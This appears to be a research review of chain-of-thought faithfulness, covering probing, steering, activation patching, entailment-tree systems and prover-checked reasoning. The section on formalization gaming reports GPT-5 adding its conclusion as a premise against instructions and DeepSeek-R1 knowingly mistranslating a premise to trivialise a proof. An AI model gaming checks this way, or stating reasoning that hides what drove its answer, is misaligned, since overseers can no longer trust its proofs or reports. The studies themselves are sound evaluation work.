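*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports probing and steering experiments on five small models, two from Gemma 2 and three from Qwen 2.5. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the activation at the final colon, before the model had written anything. For each kind of question, the researchers built the probe on 500 questions and tested it on 500 others. The accuracies in the table are averages over the five models.

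| Question | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 78% | 80% |
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | 86% | 86% |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 72% | 82% |
| Does this statement follow from the order of three objects? | 0.69–0.88 | 69% | 78% |

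The probes predicted answers best on tasks where reasoning didn't help. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out the logic answers while writing, so the probes have less to detect beforehand. That is a plausible explanation for the differences between tasks, but it doesn't fit the logic results for individual models well. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on the logic questions (24 points) and had the highest AUC there, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Weaker models may give more erratic answers, which no early probe could predict.

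For the steering experiment, the researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and steered it along w toward the opposite answer. As a control, they steered it equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w flipped more answers in all 20 combinations of model and task, usually by a wide margin. The study plots the flip rates for each steering strength but gives no overall figure. Random steering flipped up to about half the answers, as we would expect if it had disrupted the model's processing of the question and made its choice between the two options random. The contrast was clearest in the two largest models, where random steering flipped fewer answers.

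When steering produced a wrong answer, the written reasoning often went wrong in one of two ways. In *confabulation*, the model invented a premise that supported the new answer. One steered model wrote that the soccer player Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and then accepted a sentence about him as plausible. In *non-entailment*, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. Another model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then agreed that the sports car was the newest.

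GPT-5-mini classified the steered reasoning in a sample of 200 cases. Most often, in 108 cases, the reasoning had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Another 47 cases were confabulations and 40 were non-entailments. When GPT-5-mini classified the same cases again, it put 122 in the first group. Such failures became more common as the researchers steered harder, so many of the flips may reflect damaged reasoning more than a changed belief.

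Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows the model can still reason, since it has to choose falsehoods that support the new answer. This is a good reply to the charge that steering merely breaks the model, but it doesn't show that the answer came first. Steering could have made the model write the false premise, which then led it to the answer. To rule this out, they cite cases of non-entailment, in which the answer changed without support from the text. But the steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so it could have pushed the model toward "yes" at that point. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim to have changed an answer the model had settled on before reasoning.

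The method also worked poorly on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained for long reasoning. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronism questions, and steering flipped only a few more answers than random pushes did.

### What the probe may be detecting

A probe can predict a model's answer without detecting a decision. If a question mentions an iPhone at Iwo Jima, the probe might detect only that combination of words, which is enough to suggest how the model will answer. Some results suggest that the probe detects more than wording. Gemma 2 2B got about a fifth of the social questions wrong, yet the probe separated its "yes" answers from its "no" answers almost perfectly. A probe that detected only the correct answer would have done worse, so this one apparently detected the model's own judgment, even when it was wrong.

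A more direct control is to train a classifier on the words of the question alone and compare it with the probe. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) did this for a task in which Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before any reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.664 and the text-only classifier's was 0.631, a difference well within the uncertainty. The probe's AUC stayed near that level through the first three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 only at the end. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the probe predicted the decision almost perfectly from the start (AUC 0.997). On full-length conversations, the reasoning model did show a modest early signal beyond the text.

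Mendi and Bent also asked when the model's stated reason for speaking appears in its activations. The possible reasons were five types of gap in the conversation, such as a factual error or an undefined concept. Before the reasoning began, a probe identified the actual type of gap about half the time, against 29% with shuffled labels. But at that point the activations showed little agreement with the reason the model later stated. That agreement appeared during the reasoning, and by the end the probe may just have been recovering words the model had already written. The model seems to have represented the type of gap early and settled on a decision and a reason later.

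Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got a very different result with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call an outside tool, such as a weather service. On both test sets, the probes' AUC was above 0.9 before the first word of reasoning. However, one set took its "tool" and "no tool" examples from different collections, so the probe could have learned to tell the collections apart. A text-only baseline would help here too.

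At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and which way the model was steered. Steering along an unrelated direction flipped none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally generated an explanation that it couldn't play the song. When steered toward using a tool, it generated an argument that the user must want the volume control, and it set the volume to 100.

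In Qwen3-4B, the same steering flipped more decisions with reasoning switched on than off, 62% versus 29% in one comparison. Some of the effect probably passes through the written text, because reasoning shouldn't make the model easier to steer if steering only forces the final choice. But reasoning also gives the experimenter more words to steer, which could account for some of the difference.

### Patching the stated steps

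Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether a model's written steps affect its answer once it has written them. Their problems are chains of lookups among invented names, so a model can't know the answer from training. For example, a prompt might say that the guide of Pellin is Grunkum and the rival of Grunkum is Tavo, then ask for the rival of Pellin's guide. The model writes "Step 1: Grunkum" and answers "Tavo".

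In a second version of the prompt, Pellin's guide is Morvik. Both versions also include the fact that Morvik's rival is Lesk. The experimenter copies the activations for "Morvik" from the second run into the step of the first run that contains "Grunkum", then lets the model continue. The visible text still reads "Grunkum". If the model now answers "Lesk", it must have used the content of that step. Only "Lesk" counts as a positive result, so confusing the model is unlikely to produce one.

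| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the text of the step | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Patching its activations, all problems | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Patching, two lookups | 75–79% | 68.4% |
| Patching, six lookups | 75–79% | 29.7% |

For Qwen3-4B, patching a random position produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, and patching after the answer never did. These results are strong evidence that the written steps influence the answer, at least in the larger model.

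Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on their steps, most of all on easy problems, where the gap between text editing and patching reached 20 points. But part of the gap may arise because patching is a weaker intervention. They replace activations only from a given layer upward, so the lower layers still carry the original name, which the model may be able to recover. Even when they patched the underlying fact in the prompt, on which the whole chain depends, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. Text editing scored higher, so patching probably misses some steps the model uses.

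The fall to 30% in Qwen3-1.7B also has more than one possible cause. After a patch, the model must complete the remaining lookups correctly to reach the predicted answer, and it had given a correct, properly formatted solution to fewer than half of the original problems. But the researchers report that patches led to a wrong answer that was neither the original nor the predicted one at most 19% of the time, so the model probably kept its original answer in many of the six-lookup cases. It could have done so by going back to the facts in the prompt, without having had the answer in advance.

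### Why both results can hold

The two experiments used different kinds of problem. A model can judge whether a sentence about Messi is plausible in one pass, using what it learned in training. Following a chain of six invented names is much harder without writing out the steps. The probes of Cox and colleagues were also weaker on logic puzzles than on social judgments. School-science questions such as the airport one resemble the social judgments in this respect, while the invented worlds about Charlie are closer to the chains of names.

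Probing also tests for an answer before the text exists, while patching measures the text's influence afterward. The text can still change an early answer, as Cox and colleagues found on the anachronism questions. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the models' answers at most 14% of the time, so the models could usually reach the same answer without it. Replacing it with reasoning that implied the opposite answer changed the same models' answers 52% to 78% of the time.

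### Prior beliefs and the use of reasoning

The strength of an early answer matters as well. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* estimates a model's prior belief from the probabilities it gives each option when it answers without reasoning. The belief is strong if most of the probability goes to one option. The study then divides chain of thought into two stages. If Q is the question, B the prior belief, R the reasoning and A the answer, then

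P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B).

The first factor is how the belief affects what the model writes, and the second is how it affects the way the model uses that text. The main results are for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. When its belief was strong, Mistral wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer reasons for rejecting the other options, and more often argued for the answer it already favored. The relevance and completeness of that reasoning also had less effect on the final answer.

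To separate the two stages, the study gave one model's reasoning to another that initially preferred a different answer. Models followed the other model's reasoning 38% to 51% of the time when their beliefs were strong, and 57% to 83% of the time when their beliefs were weak. A confident model is often right to reject an argument against its answer, so this difference needn't be a bias. But Mistral also tended to keep its answers when it was confidently wrong. The analysis is correlational, so some other feature of the questions could explain part of the pattern.

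Supplying premises may weaken the effect. On StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated facts, reasoning raised Mistral's accuracy by 3.5 points when it had to recall the facts and by 7.4 points when they were supplied with the question. Llama3-8B showed a similar difference, but OLMo2-7B gained slightly less from reasoning when the facts were supplied. If the first two results are typical, a tree built from supplied premises is more likely to change a model's answer than one built from memory.

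Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared what happens inside a model when it answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into many separate features, each of which roughly corresponds to a concept. They then removed the features common to both cases and measured the fall in the probability of the answer ŷ:

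Δp = P(ŷ | original activation) − P(ŷ | activation without the shared features).

Removing shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of other active features. But the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Examples with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some influential concepts never appeared in the written reasoning.

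A large Δp shows that the direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after the reasoning. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence of faithfulness, but they kept only questions on which the two answers agreed. Like the tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues, Δp also can't rule out that the answer and the reasoning each came from the question, without either depending on the other.

### Commitment or first guess

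An early answer may be only a first guess that the model then tests. People often solve problems this way, and trying to build a valid entailment tree is one way to test a guess. The reasoning would then start after the answer but could still change it.

Researchers can track how a model's answer changes by interrupting its reasoning at successive points. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the full record as a sequence (p₀, p₁, …, p_K), where p₀ gives the probability of each answer before any reasoning and p_k gives the probabilities after the first k tokens. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version, forcing the model to answer after each sentence. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

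The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports, because such a record looks the same whether the model checked a correct first guess and kept it or never reconsidered its answer. Not all models settle on an answer early. On math problems it eventually solved, the model Garcia tested had the right answer after its first step less than 5% of the time.

A model's confidence in its guess is more revealing than the guess alone. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate this confidence throughout the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 was more than 90% confident from the start. It still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while its confidence barely changed. On a question about Python 3, it first favored an answer that was right for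 Python 2. Its reasoning then identified the difference between the versions, and the probe's estimate shifted at about the same time as the text.

The first case was typical of easy MMLU questions. On the harder GPQA questions, the probes started near chance and improved at about the same rate as a second model that judged the answer from the text alone. Doubts in the text were also partly informative, since DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or backtracked about half as often per step when its confidence stayed above 90% throughout. But Boppana and colleagues found that neither changes of mind in the text nor changes in the probe consistently came first, so an expression of doubt doesn't prove that the model was testing its answer at that moment.

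Reasoning can also make an answer more biased. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models for numerical estimates in cases where a higher or lower number would favor a good cause. In every model, the first estimate in the reasoning was less biased than the final answer. An overseer who checked only whether the model had settled on an answer early would miss bias that grows during the reasoning.

Cases where the first guess is wrong are the most informative. If the model uses its reasoning to test the guess, it should abandon wrong guesses more often than right ones. On the logic questions of Cox and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 65% without reasoning to 90% with it, so its reasoning must have corrected many answers. On the social questions, its accuracy went from 90% to 89%. As with LogiQA, many answers could have changed in both directions while the average barely moved.

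An experimenter could also plant a wrong guess. For the airport question, they would steer the model toward "more aircraft" while it reads the question and stop steering before it writes the first premise. A model that tests its guess should find that more aircraft don't relieve congestion and switch to another option. If the model keeps the planted answer, its tree may support more aircraft, which would indicate that the tree depends on that answer, or runways, which would indicate that it depends only on the question.

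## Systems in which the answer must be computed from the tree

The experiments so far test models that could have answered without their trees. A designer can rule that out by giving the final decision to a component that receives only the finished tree, or a score computed from it. Somov and colleagues used a simple version, in which an external program computed decisions from rubrics and checklists. The answer then does come from the tree, but if the component that built the tree already favored an answer, it could have chosen the tree's contents to fit.

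### Deriving everything before looking up the question

The iterative version of ProofWriter, which derives one conclusion at a time until nothing new follows, removes this opportunity almost completely. Its network receives the facts and rules of an invented world but not the question. After the network has finished, a simple search looks for the statement in question among the conclusions. In Charlie's world, the network would derive that Charlie is kind, young and quiet even if the question were about someone else.

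The answer is "True" if the search finds the statement, "False" if it finds the negation, and, in the open-world setting, "Unknown" if it finds neither. An "Unknown" answer has no tree to support it, and its reliability depends on how well the network searches for conclusions.

Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions of ProofWriter on worlds written for questions of up to three steps, then tested them on five-step questions in the open-world setting.

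| Version | Answers right | Proofs right |
|---|---|---|
| All-At-Once (answer first) | 93.7% | 35.1% |
| Iterative | 98.8% | 86.4% |

On the hand-written worlds about birds and circuits, the iterative version got 97.0% of both answers and proofs right.

At depth 5, answers are still correct more often than proofs, by 12.4 points, even though every "True" or "False" comes from a conclusion the network derived. This is probably because the network writes each conclusion before the rule and facts that support it, so it can write a correct conclusion and then cite the wrong sentences. The answer depends on the conclusions but not on the citations, and a reader needs both to follow the proof.

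The method also takes a lot of computation. Some of the test worlds have 21 conclusions to derive, most of them irrelevant to any one question, and each new conclusion lengthens the input, which is limited to 512 tokens by default.

### Choosing the premises before drawing the conclusion

Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, object to the order within ProofWriter's steps, arguing that a faithful reasoner must choose its premises before drawing a conclusion from them. They add that ProofWriter's network can read all the sentences it is given at every step, so it may use some that it doesn't cite.

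Sanyal and colleagues looked for cases where ProofWriter's conclusion didn't come from the sentences it cited. They took worlds with unfamiliar names on which the iterative version had made mistakes, deleted every irrelevant sentence, and put the sentences back a few at a time. Given only "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", ProofWriter correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When "Steve is blue" was added, it concluded that Dave is quiet and cited the same two sentences. The name Dave wasn't in the input, but it does occur in ProofWriter's usual worlds. Because the researchers started from known failures, such cases don't show how often this happens, but they do show that a conclusion can come from somewhere other than its citations.

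Their own system, FaiRR, divides each step among three networks.

- The rule selector receives the statement, the facts and the rules. It picks one rule or decides to stop.
- The fact selector receives the statement, the chosen rule and the facts. It picks the facts to use with that rule.
- The composer receives only the chosen rule and facts, and writes the conclusion.

If the question is whether Charlie is quiet, the selectors might choose "Kind people are young" and "Charlie is kind". The composer, which is not given the question, then writes "Charlie is young". As in ProofWriter, a search through the conclusions gives the answer.

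FaiRR was slightly less accurate than the iterative ProofWriter on questions of up to three steps, getting 99.2% of answers and 98.8% of proofs right, compared with 99.8% and 99.7%. With unfamiliar names, FaiRR was more accurate, getting 96.8% of answers right compared with 89.6%. It also ran about 3.5 times faster.

Some of that speed comes from showing the statement to the selectors, which lets them skip irrelevant conclusions. FaiRR therefore fixes the order within each step but loses the protection ProofWriter got from hiding the question. The rule selector also directly controls one of the three answers, because the answer is "Unknown" if it stops before the system finds a proof. Sanyal and colleagues read 50 of FaiRR's errors and found that 80% came from stopping too early. These are probably ordinary mistakes, but a selector biased toward "Unknown" from the start would produce the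 same record.

### Selection-Inference

Creswell and Shanahan divide the work similarly for both invented worlds and school science. Their system has four parts, and the table shows the input to each on a multiple-choice question.

| Component | What it receives | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Selection model | The question, the facts and earlier conclusions | Which statements to combine next |
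| Inference model | Only the selected statements | What follows from them |
| Halter, first stage | The question and the latest conclusion | Whether the system can answer yet |
| Halter, second stage | The latest conclusion and the options | Which option matches the conclusion best |

The selection model can only output labels such as "sent 3", which the system replaces with the corresponding sentences, so the model cannot invent premises. Creswell and Shanahan found that the system made up facts in at most 1% of EntailmentBank problems, while Proof + Answer did so in 60% of problems when distractors were present.

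The second stage of the halter is the safeguard against answering from the question, but on ProofWriter problems Creswell and Shanahan merge the two stages, so one prompt contains both the statement in question and the latest conclusion. They defend this by noting that every statement in the data set has an opposite, so a guess from the statement alone would be right half the time. That is a good defense for invented worlds, but it wouldn't work for ordinary yes-or-no questions, where a model could guess the answer from the statement's plausibility.

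On multiple-choice questions, the halter picks the option that most closely matches the trace's conclusion, even if the conclusion doesn't support that option. If the trace ended at "An airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes", the best match would still be "more runways", though the conclusion doesn't mention congestion. The first stage is meant to prevent this, but it has the question as input when it makes its own judgment. Even when Creswell and Shanahan supplied the annotated proof, the halter chose the right option only 88.8% of the time.

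The full system also searches, developing several reasoning traces in parallel and keeping the best. Another language model, the *value function*, scores each candidate step given the question and the reasoning so far.

| Test | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, all depths | 78.3% | 88.1% |
| ProofWriter, five steps | 38.4% | 63.4% |
| EntailmentBank, relevant facts only | 72.4% | 83.2% |
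| EntailmentBank, with distractors | 55.9% | 72.9% |

Search helps most where there are more ways to go wrong. But when training the value function, Creswell and Shanahan counted a step as correct only if it was valid and on the shortest path to the right answer. A high score can therefore mean that the step is valid, that it leads toward the answer the value function predicts, or both.

### When Entailer's proofs change its answer

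Entailer works backward from each candidate answer. It turns the answer into a hypothesis, prompts its model for premises that would entail that hypothesis, and then tries to prove the premises in the same way. The component that writes the premises is given the hypothesis they must support, and it will write some for almost any hypothesis. An early version supported the claim that a rabbit has six legs with the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. Each tree is therefore built to support a conclusion chosen in advance, and only the comparison between trees can determine the answer.

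The comparison relies on three scores, all from the same model and all between 0 and 1. The direct score s_d(H) is the model's confidence that a statement H is true. The step score s_e is its confidence that the premises entail H. The proof score combines them:

s_r(H) = s(p₁) × s(p₂) × … × s(pₙ) × s_e,

where s(p) is the score of premise p. In its most thorough setting, Entailer samples six sets of premises for each hypothesis, discards any set with a premise or step score below 0.5, and keeps the set with the highest product.

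Below the root, Entailer keeps a proof of a premise only if the proof score is higher than the direct score. Otherwise it discards the proof, and the premise becomes a leaf. This condition is hard to meet because the proof score is a product. If a premise has a direct score of 0.90, a proof from two further premises needs its three scores, one for each premise and one for the inference, to average more than about 0.966 (0.966³ ≈ 0.90). Entailer therefore leaves its most confident beliefs unexplained, including any that are wrong.

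The root is an exception because it must always have a proof. The final comparison doesn't use its direct score, and the hypothesis with the highest proof score wins. Here is an example with invented scores for two of the airport options.

| Candidate | Direct score | Premise scores | Step score | Proof score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More runways | 0.70 | 0.98 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Flight information | 0.80 | 0.90 and 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

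The model would choose flight information if asked directly. Entailer chooses more runways, and would do so even if the direct score for flight information were 0.99, because it keeps the direct answer only if that answer's tree also scores highest. The combined mode, which compares the direct answer's score with the proof scores, would also choose more runways, because the proof score of 0.88 for more runways is higher than the direct score of 0.80 for flight information. If that direct score were 0.92, the combined mode would choose flight information despite its weak proof.

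Proofs are most likely to change the answer when the model is unsure of a hypothesis but sure of the premises. In an example from Tafjord and colleagues, their model was unsure whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but confident that armor is metal and that metals conduct.

Entailer's failures showed that a premise can nearly repeat the hypothesis. Suppose one of the six sampled sets for flight information contains "Flight information greatly relieves airport congestion", with a score of 0.80, alongside an obvious truth at 0.99 and a step score of 0.99. The proof score is then 0.78, far above the 0.47 of the real argument. Because Entailer keeps the highest-scoring set, it would select the near copy, and the comparison between proofs would again depend partly on the model's direct scores for the hypotheses.

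Some evidence suggests that this doesn't happen most of the time. On a set of 500 questions, Entailer and the direct method both got 75.2% right, and Entailer missed 51 that the direct method answered correctly. If both figures come from the same configuration, Entailer must have correctly answered another 51 that the direct method missed. The trees would then have changed at least a fifth of the answers without improving accuracy.

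### FAME

*Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called FAME. Like Entailer, FAME builds a tree for each option, but it works forward from facts in a fixed collection, so it can't make up premises. A controller receives the hypothesis, the unfinished tree and up to 25 candidate premises. It can retrieve more facts, combine some premises, or stop and declare the hypothesis proved or unproved. A separate module receives only the chosen premises and writes the conclusion. FAME looks ahead by trying out 30 actions and favoring those that lead to better trees.

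It answered 67.1% of the EntailmentBank questions correctly when it had to find the facts itself, compared with 53.1% for an Entailer of the same size. When given only the relevant facts, it answered 91.5% correctly, compared with 83.2% for Selection-Inference with search.

Hong and colleagues say that FAME's answers follow from its trees, but the scoring of the options weakens this. Written out in full, the formula is

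score = ¼ × validity + ¼ × support + ½ × P(proved).

Validity is the average score of the steps, support measures how well the tree's last conclusion matches or entails the hypothesis, and P(proved) is the probability that the controller labels the hypothesis proved. One weak step lowers an average much less than it lowers Entailer's product. If one step's score in a three-step tree falls from 0.98 to 0.10, the option's score drops by only about 0.07, while P(proved) alone can change it by up to 0.5.

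The controller's training makes this worse. For wrong options, Hong and colleagues trained it to declare the hypothesis unproved at every stage, including the first, before any tree exists. This rewards the controller for recognizing wrong answers from the hypothesis alone, and its judgment makes up half the score.

An ablation by Hong and colleagues fits this reading. When they removed step validity from the tree's score, accuracy on the development questions fell from 67.7% to 61.0%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. FAME could evidently choose most of its right answers without checking whether the steps were valid. Three students also examined FAME's trees for 50 questions. Only 46% had true premises, valid steps and a conclusion that supported the chosen answer, compared with 24% for Entailer. In 18% of cases, FAME's conclusion didn't support the chosen answer.

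### Steering through the choice of premises

Better scoring could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would leave a more basic one. Suppose the facts for the airport question also include these two:

- As passengers get more flight information, late departures decrease.
- As late departures decrease, air traffic congestion decreases.

If the selection model picks them, the inference model can soundly conclude that congestion decreases as passengers get more flight information, and the halter will answer "flight information for passengers". Now suppose the selection model picked them because the user had remarked that passengers are probably the problem. Every step is valid, and no component after the selection model has read the remark. The causal picture is then

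question → favored answer → tree → stated answer.

The tree did help to produce the stated answer, so this case isn't quite post-hoc rationalization. This case is also hard to detect by step corruption. If an experimenter edits one of the two premises, the answer will probably change, because the halter has no other information to use. The tree accurately records how the system got from the premises to the answer, but it omits why the system used these premises and not the ones about runways.

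Some subjects leave more room for steering than others. In Charlie's world, if the facts are consistent and every inference is sound, no choice of premises can prove both that he is quiet and that he isn't, so a biased selector can only prevent the system from finding a proof. School science leaves more room, because several options can each have an acceptable tree, and often there is no argument for which measure helps *most*.

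Selectors rely heavily on the question. Sanyal and colleagues found that the final proof needed almost every conclusion FaiRR drew, while many of ProofWriter's were unnecessary. Searching toward a goal is sensible and doesn't show that the answer was already determined. But a selector that can pick steps this well toward a true conclusion could also pick them toward an answer chosen in advance.

Hiding the question from the selector would solve the problem but quickly becomes impractical, because 25 candidate premises allow 300 possible pairs and 2,300 possible triples for the first step alone. Entailer and FAME instead reduce the problem by building a tree for every option. A system can then favor one option only through the scores or by searching better for that option's tree, and an overseer can inspect both.

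Because the components are separate, an experimenter could also run a direct test by adding a hint, such as a professor's opinion, only to the selection model's copy of the question. If the final answer changed to the hinted option, the hint could only have influenced it through the choice of premises.

### Trees that a theorem prover checks

Several newer systems translate each step into formal logic and check it with a theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs. This gives better evidence that the step is valid, but it doesn't by itself make the answer depend on the tree.

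*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) describes a system called Hybrid Reasoning, in which a language model writes a tree followed by a verdict of true, false or uncertain. A prover checks each step separately. A verdict of true or false stands even if every step fails the check. If the verdict is uncertain, the prover tries to prove the statement or its negation from the original premises and the steps that passed.

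These repairs raised average accuracy on ProverQA, a difficult logic test, from 65.0% to 78.8%. Canoğlu and Qara had good reason to keep the prover from overruling definite verdicts, since it changed only 13 of 2,500 when they let it and broke more right answers than it fixed. For a definite verdict, the checked tree is only a signal of reliability. On the FOLIO logic problems, the model's verdicts were right 87.4% of the time when every step passed and 78.5% when only some did. Canoğlu and Qara say they don't assume that a validated step is a faithful account of the model's reasoning. A repaired answer comes from a formal proof, but the prover found that proof, and most of the improvement remained when the prover worked from the original premises alone.

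Other systems start from the answer. In *Theoria* (2026), one component proposes an answer and another turns it into a series of checkable steps. These steps don't produce the answer, but the second component can reject it if it finds a false fact or an unjustified leap. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes a loop in which the hypothesis is fixed and a model rewrites the explanation, using the failed proof steps as feedback, until the prover accepts it. The resulting argument can be valid, but the procedure is designed to justify a hypothesis that was already chosen.

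*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) traces backward from the answer to find which verified steps support it. In one example, the trace identified four steps and four of the six premises. Such a trace can show which steps the answer logically needs, but it can't show that the model used those steps to choose the answer.

### Whether models bend the premises to make a proof succeed

A prover checks only the formulas it receives. If a model mistranslates a premise, or adds one that the problem doesn't contain, the proof can pass without showing that the conclusion follows from the problem. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 exploit this. The models translated 303 logic problems into Lean, a proof-checking language, and tried to prove each conclusion or its negation.

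In one set of runs, the model wrote the translation and the proof together. Kim and colleagues sometimes told it which answer to prove, and in some of those runs they added that a literal translation might not be enough. For each problem where they specified the answer, they asked the model to prove the statement in one run and its opposite in another. A model that distorts premises to fit a required answer should often manage to prove both.

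This was rare. On the 203 FOLIO problems, the models proved both directions for 7 to 11 problems in each condition, and for no more than 4 once Kim and colleagues had removed problems with faulty data. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 judge 124 proofs that reached a wrong definite answer, and it judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. The hint about literal translation raised the share of unfaithful translations among these errors from 16.0% (12 cases) to 34.7% (17 cases), but these numbers are small.

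Kim and colleagues conclude that neither model systematically games the task when it writes everything in one pass. This is some of the more reassuring evidence available, because the experiment fixed the answer in advance and the models mostly didn't invent support for it. The evidence is weaker for subtly wrong translations, which the judge sometimes missed. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. It concluded in its reasoning that the answer was uncertain but answered "True", and the judge didn't notice the change of meaning.

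The results differed when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages. The model first translated the problem, then had to write a proof without changing the translation. GPT-5 added premises in the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, although its instructions forbade this. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analyzed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to do this after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 added a premise only once, and its errors came from the translation stage.

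Both patterns occur in one problem, where the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof also needs a rule linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that translating the premise as a statement about the last Olympics would make the theorem trivial, then translated it that way. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as a premise.

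A program can catch what GPT-5 did by comparing the premises before and after the second stage and rejecting any proof that changes them. This check would miss what DeepSeek-R1 did, because the premises didn't change after the translation. To detect that, someone has to compare the formal premises with the original sentences. The judge model also missed this case.

GPT-5 answered "Uncertain" on the medals problem even though the checker had accepted its proof, apparently because it detected that the added premise was illegitimate. It could do this only because the experiment let it write its own answer. A system that automatically took its answer from any accepted proof would have answered "True", based on a proof that assumed its own conclusion.

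## Training models so that answers depend on explanations

A component that receives only the finished tree has to base its answer on that tree, but most language models write the reasoning and the answer as a single text. Developers can instead try to train such a model to base its answer on the reasoning it writes, or at least to report accurately what influenced its answer. Experiments so far have used chains of thought and other short explanations, not entailment trees.

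### Explanations written backward from the answer

Many questions have known answers but no worked reasoning, so developers often give a model a question and its answer and ask it to write the reasoning that connects them. Researchers call this reverse chain-of-thought generation, and it resembles what EntailmentBank's annotators did. A student model trained on the results must later write similar reasoning without seeing the answer.

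*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the answer to a question shapes the reasoning.

- **Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the reasoning. It leaves out words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.
- **Trajectory anchoring** is how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next word. It is the average of H(next word | Q, R so far) − H(next word | Q, A, R so far), where H is entropy.
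- **Probabilistic anchoring** is how much easier the reasoning makes the answer to predict. If ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token, the score is [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / −ℓ(A | Q), limited to between 0 and 1.

A high probabilistic score isn't necessarily a fault, because sound reasoning should also make its conclusion easier to predict. Trajectory anchoring is better evidence that the model was working toward an answer it already had. A model that has seen the answer "more runways" can confidently start its explanation with runways, while one that hasn't might just as easily start with passengers.

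An obvious remedy is to tell the model to reveal the answer only at the end. The table shows the scores on a common scale, where lower scores mean less dependence on the answer.

| Instructions to the writing model | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, in stronger terms | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
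| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Hiding the answer made the text look slightly less dependent on it, but trajectory anchoring rose. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear because they are trying not to, which is consistent with the scores but not tested by them.

Their own remedy, in the last row, is to have the model write an outline first. The outline lists moves, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and describes each without its result ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). The model then writes the full reasoning from this outline. The model can see the answer throughout, so it can still choose an outline that fits the answer.

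Student models learned more from outlined reasoning than from ordinary reverse reasoning. On ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on ordinary reverse reasoning, 56.3 after training on outlined reasoning, and 59.5 when the outlined data came from a teacher model specially trained to write outlines. On AIME 2025, a difficult math competition, its score fell from 70.0% before this training to 33.3% with ordinary reverse reasoning and 44.2% with the best outlined data.

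Peng and colleagues blame the drop in AIME scores on a confident, linear style of reasoning that fails when the writer doesn't already know the answer. But their data also contained little math as hard as AIME, and their AIME comparison includes no student trained on reasoning written without the answer. They made that comparison on ArenaHard with a smaller data set, where training on such reasoning led to a score of 45.2 and training on ordinary reverse reasoning led to 44.0. Showing the writer the answer may therefore explain only a small part of the AIME drop.

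### LIFT

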